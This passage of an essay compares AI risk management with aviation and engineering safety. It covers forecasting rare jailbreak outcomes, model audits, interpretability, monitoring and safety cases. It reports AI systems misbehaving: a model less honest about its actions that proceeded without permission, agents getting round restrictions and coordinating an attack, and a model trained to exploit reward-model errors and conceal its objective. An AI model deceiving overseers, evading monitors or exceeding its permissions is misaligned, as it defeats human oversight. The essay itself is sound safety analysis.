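4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, ψₙ = (b + ln n)/a, which converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, one of which gives the straight line here.

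If p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent by the same factor. In a made-up example, the worst of 100 queries produces the harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase therefore divides the exponent by 1.5. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about 1 in 15 for the worst of a million. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures.

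Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

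The method extrapolates, as the regression for Challenger's O-rings did. Jones and colleagues tested it on samples at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also assumed that users would send the same mix of queries as the testers, although attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses for a model. More fundamentally, the method can estimate how often a known failure mode will occur but cannot reveal an unknown one, because someone has to name the harmful answer before anyone can calculate its probability.

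### Experience with models that are soon replaced

Downer attributes the safety of airliners largely to designs that change little over decades. AI developers often replace a model within months, and a small change between versions does not guarantee similar behaviour. At the end of September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's explanation that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. Aviation regulators usually predict a new aircraft model's record from that of the last one. That method would have given the wrong answer here, but OpenAI's tests caught the problem.

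*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, and that some of its safety practices conflict with established risk management.

On the other hand, AI developers have advantages that engineers of metal lacked. Comets built to the same drawings could fail after very different numbers of flights, but two copies of a model have identical weights. A developer can run the same input a thousand times, or change one word and compare the answers. Recording every number that the network calculates is also possible, whereas de Havilland had a few strain gauges. (Understanding the numbers is another matter.)

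Experience also builds up quickly. In two days, a service with a billion weekly users handles more queries than the Boeing 737 made flights in 27 years, even if each person asks only one question a week. But a chatbot's failures can be harder to notice than an air crash. Someone who follows its bad medical advice may fall ill without anyone connecting the two. The evidence about thalidomide was similarly scattered before any doctor put it together.

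Developers can also carry some experience from one model to the next by turning past failures into tests. After a long-running model got around its restrictions in 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks where the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier safeguards had, and reviewers judged everything it missed to be of low severity. Investigators could not have repeated the Elba Comet's last flight to test a new safeguard. Such replays are limited, however, to failures that somebody has already noticed.

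### Many agents and identical copies

Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems would be prone to Perrow's normal accidents. The argument is stronger for systems of many agents. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident could form more than 700,000 pairs, and they communicated through a message board that nobody had planned for. Agents also act faster than people can follow, which leaves little time to step in.

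The incident only partly fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which several small, unrelated faults combine by chance. Hundreds of agents shared the same tendency to look for a way around a task they could not do, and staff had seen warnings for weeks. The unplanned message board made the harm worse by turning that tendency into a joint attack. Still, the incident looks more like a shared design flaw combined with missed warnings than an unforeseeable coincidence. Many-agent systems may well produce normal accidents in future.

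Identical copies make such flaws more serious. The weakest Comet failed first, and the operators of the others could have taken its loss as a warning. Copies of a model do not wear out at different rates, so an input that causes one to fail will tend to cause all of them to fail. Using one copy to check another has the same problem as the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested, probably in a worse form, because the copies share every learned weakness. However, developers can repair or withdraw every copy at once, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

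Leveson responded to Perrow by proposing to remove interactions and give people more time to respond. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes similar measures. The company now cuts its training computers off from the live internet and has its strongest models try to escape or to reach agents that should be isolated from them. It also monitors its most advanced models in most settings, because the incident showed that isolation alone was not enough. But a model that can find a gap in the sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitor, so developers should not estimate the chance of both failing by multiplying the two failure rates.

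### Audits of models with planted flaws

Better tests and barriers don't settle whether examining a network's internals can reveal problems that tests miss. Researchers can test this by planting a flaw in a network and seeing who finds it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported such an experiment.

Researchers gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, even where the scoring was mistaken. They first trained the model on invented documents describing the scoring errors, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, and it avoided admitting its objective when questioned.

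Four teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed, using a mixture of questioning, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites this experiment as early practical experience with interpretability tools. The result is limited evidence for the tools because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals, and either could have made the difference. There were also only four teams, so if they were equally placed and one was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one.

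Later comparisons have favoured tests of behaviour. In October 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secrets and then tried to extract them. The most successful method was usually to write the first words of a cooperative answer for the model to continue. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent used different sets of tools to investigate 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful, apparently because it could not make good use of their output.

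All these auditors knew there was a flaw to find. As in DARPA's contest, somebody had also thought of the flaws already, so a good score is only indirect evidence about finding unanticipated failures.

### The debate over interpretability as protection

Amodei argued in April 2025 that many of the risks of AI arise because its developers don't understand how it works, so they cannot predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Questioning a model is an unreliable way to find out whether it is deceptive, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists. He wanted something like a medical scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

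Amodei gave Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but feared that extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean the researchers had found at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's features.

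Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, criticising a view he had once held. His main objection was that people held behavioural tests to a much higher standard than interpretability, which has equally serious problems. Its tools make errors, and networks store many concepts in overlapping form. It is also very hard to prove that a network has no mechanism for deception, because a search that finds none may have missed it. He thought that, without a major breakthrough, neither approach was likely to become highly reliable for systems much more capable than people.

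Nanda instead proposed combining many imperfect methods. Interpretability would be useful because it might catch what other methods miss. If two methods each catch 80% of dangerous models, 4% will get past both when their errors are independent, but 20% will when both miss the same models.

One reader of the post objected that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest. Another replied that this is a distant prospect, because existing explanations account for only about 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they cover. A stronger objection was that behavioural methods might work less well in practice than research suggests. Companies put much more effort into shaping how a commercial model talks than researchers do with experimental models, so its answers may be a poorer guide to what is happening inside. The same objection applies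 to the audits with planted flaws. Nanda agreed in principle, but thought that some behavioural methods could still work on models shaped this heavily.

Nanda has since become more pessimistic about the field's original aim. Robert Wiblin, in his introduction to an interview with him, wrote that the most ambitious version of it was "probably dead". Other critics never thought the approach promising. The 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that anything researchers hoped to do with interpretability would probably be easier without it.

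That goes too far, because suppressing the signals linked to artificial scenarios in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave researchers information about the value of the tests that better scores on the same tests could not have. The "toxic persona" feature also let researchers detect a change before the usual questions did. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew what kind of problem they were looking for. Apart from glitch tokens, interpretability has so far mainly helped researchers check for problems they already suspected. This record fits Nanda's view better than Amodei's hopes, although Anthropic's 2027 deadline has not yet passed.

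### Safety cases

If no single method is reliable enough, developers need a way to combine several. Other industries use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

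OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 made safety cases a goal for training its most advanced models. The company called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company. As The Indian Express and Mowshowitz describe them, they would combine five kinds of evidence:

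| Evidence | Examples | A way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks and scoring | Manual and automated reviews, penalties for cheating | Reviewers overlook tasks that reward bad behaviour |
| Tests of behaviour | Worst-case stress tests, tracking of test recognition | The model behaves differently in real use |
| Containment | Attacks on the sandbox by other models | The attackers miss a gap that a later model finds |
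| Monitoring | Live alerts, automatic pauses, tamper-proof records | The monitor does not recognise a new kind of harm |
| Company decisions | Written dissents, approval by senior staff, investigation of incidents | Managers approve a run despite the evidence |

These kinds of evidence can interfere with each other. Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning, which may contain plans to cheat. If the automatic graders used in training also saw that reasoning and penalised those plans, the model might learn to leave them out and still cheat. Under the guidelines, developers should therefore not show the reasoning to the graders.

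In November 2026 OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company proposed on 30 November that all developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, starting with their ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

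A safety case can fail the same way as NASA's retention rationales, which gave reasons to keep a design that people had already decided to fly. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. OpenAI's written dissents could help prevent this if the people who write them have the power to delay a training run.

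Mowshowitz thought the plan far better than existing practice but doubted that it would be enough for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried that it relied on listing the risks, since a list leaves out the failures nobody anticipated. He also wanted companies to treat any attempt at forbidden behaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. A blocked attempt reveals much the same tendency as a successful one, before anyone outside the company is harmed. Airlines investigate near misses for the same reason.
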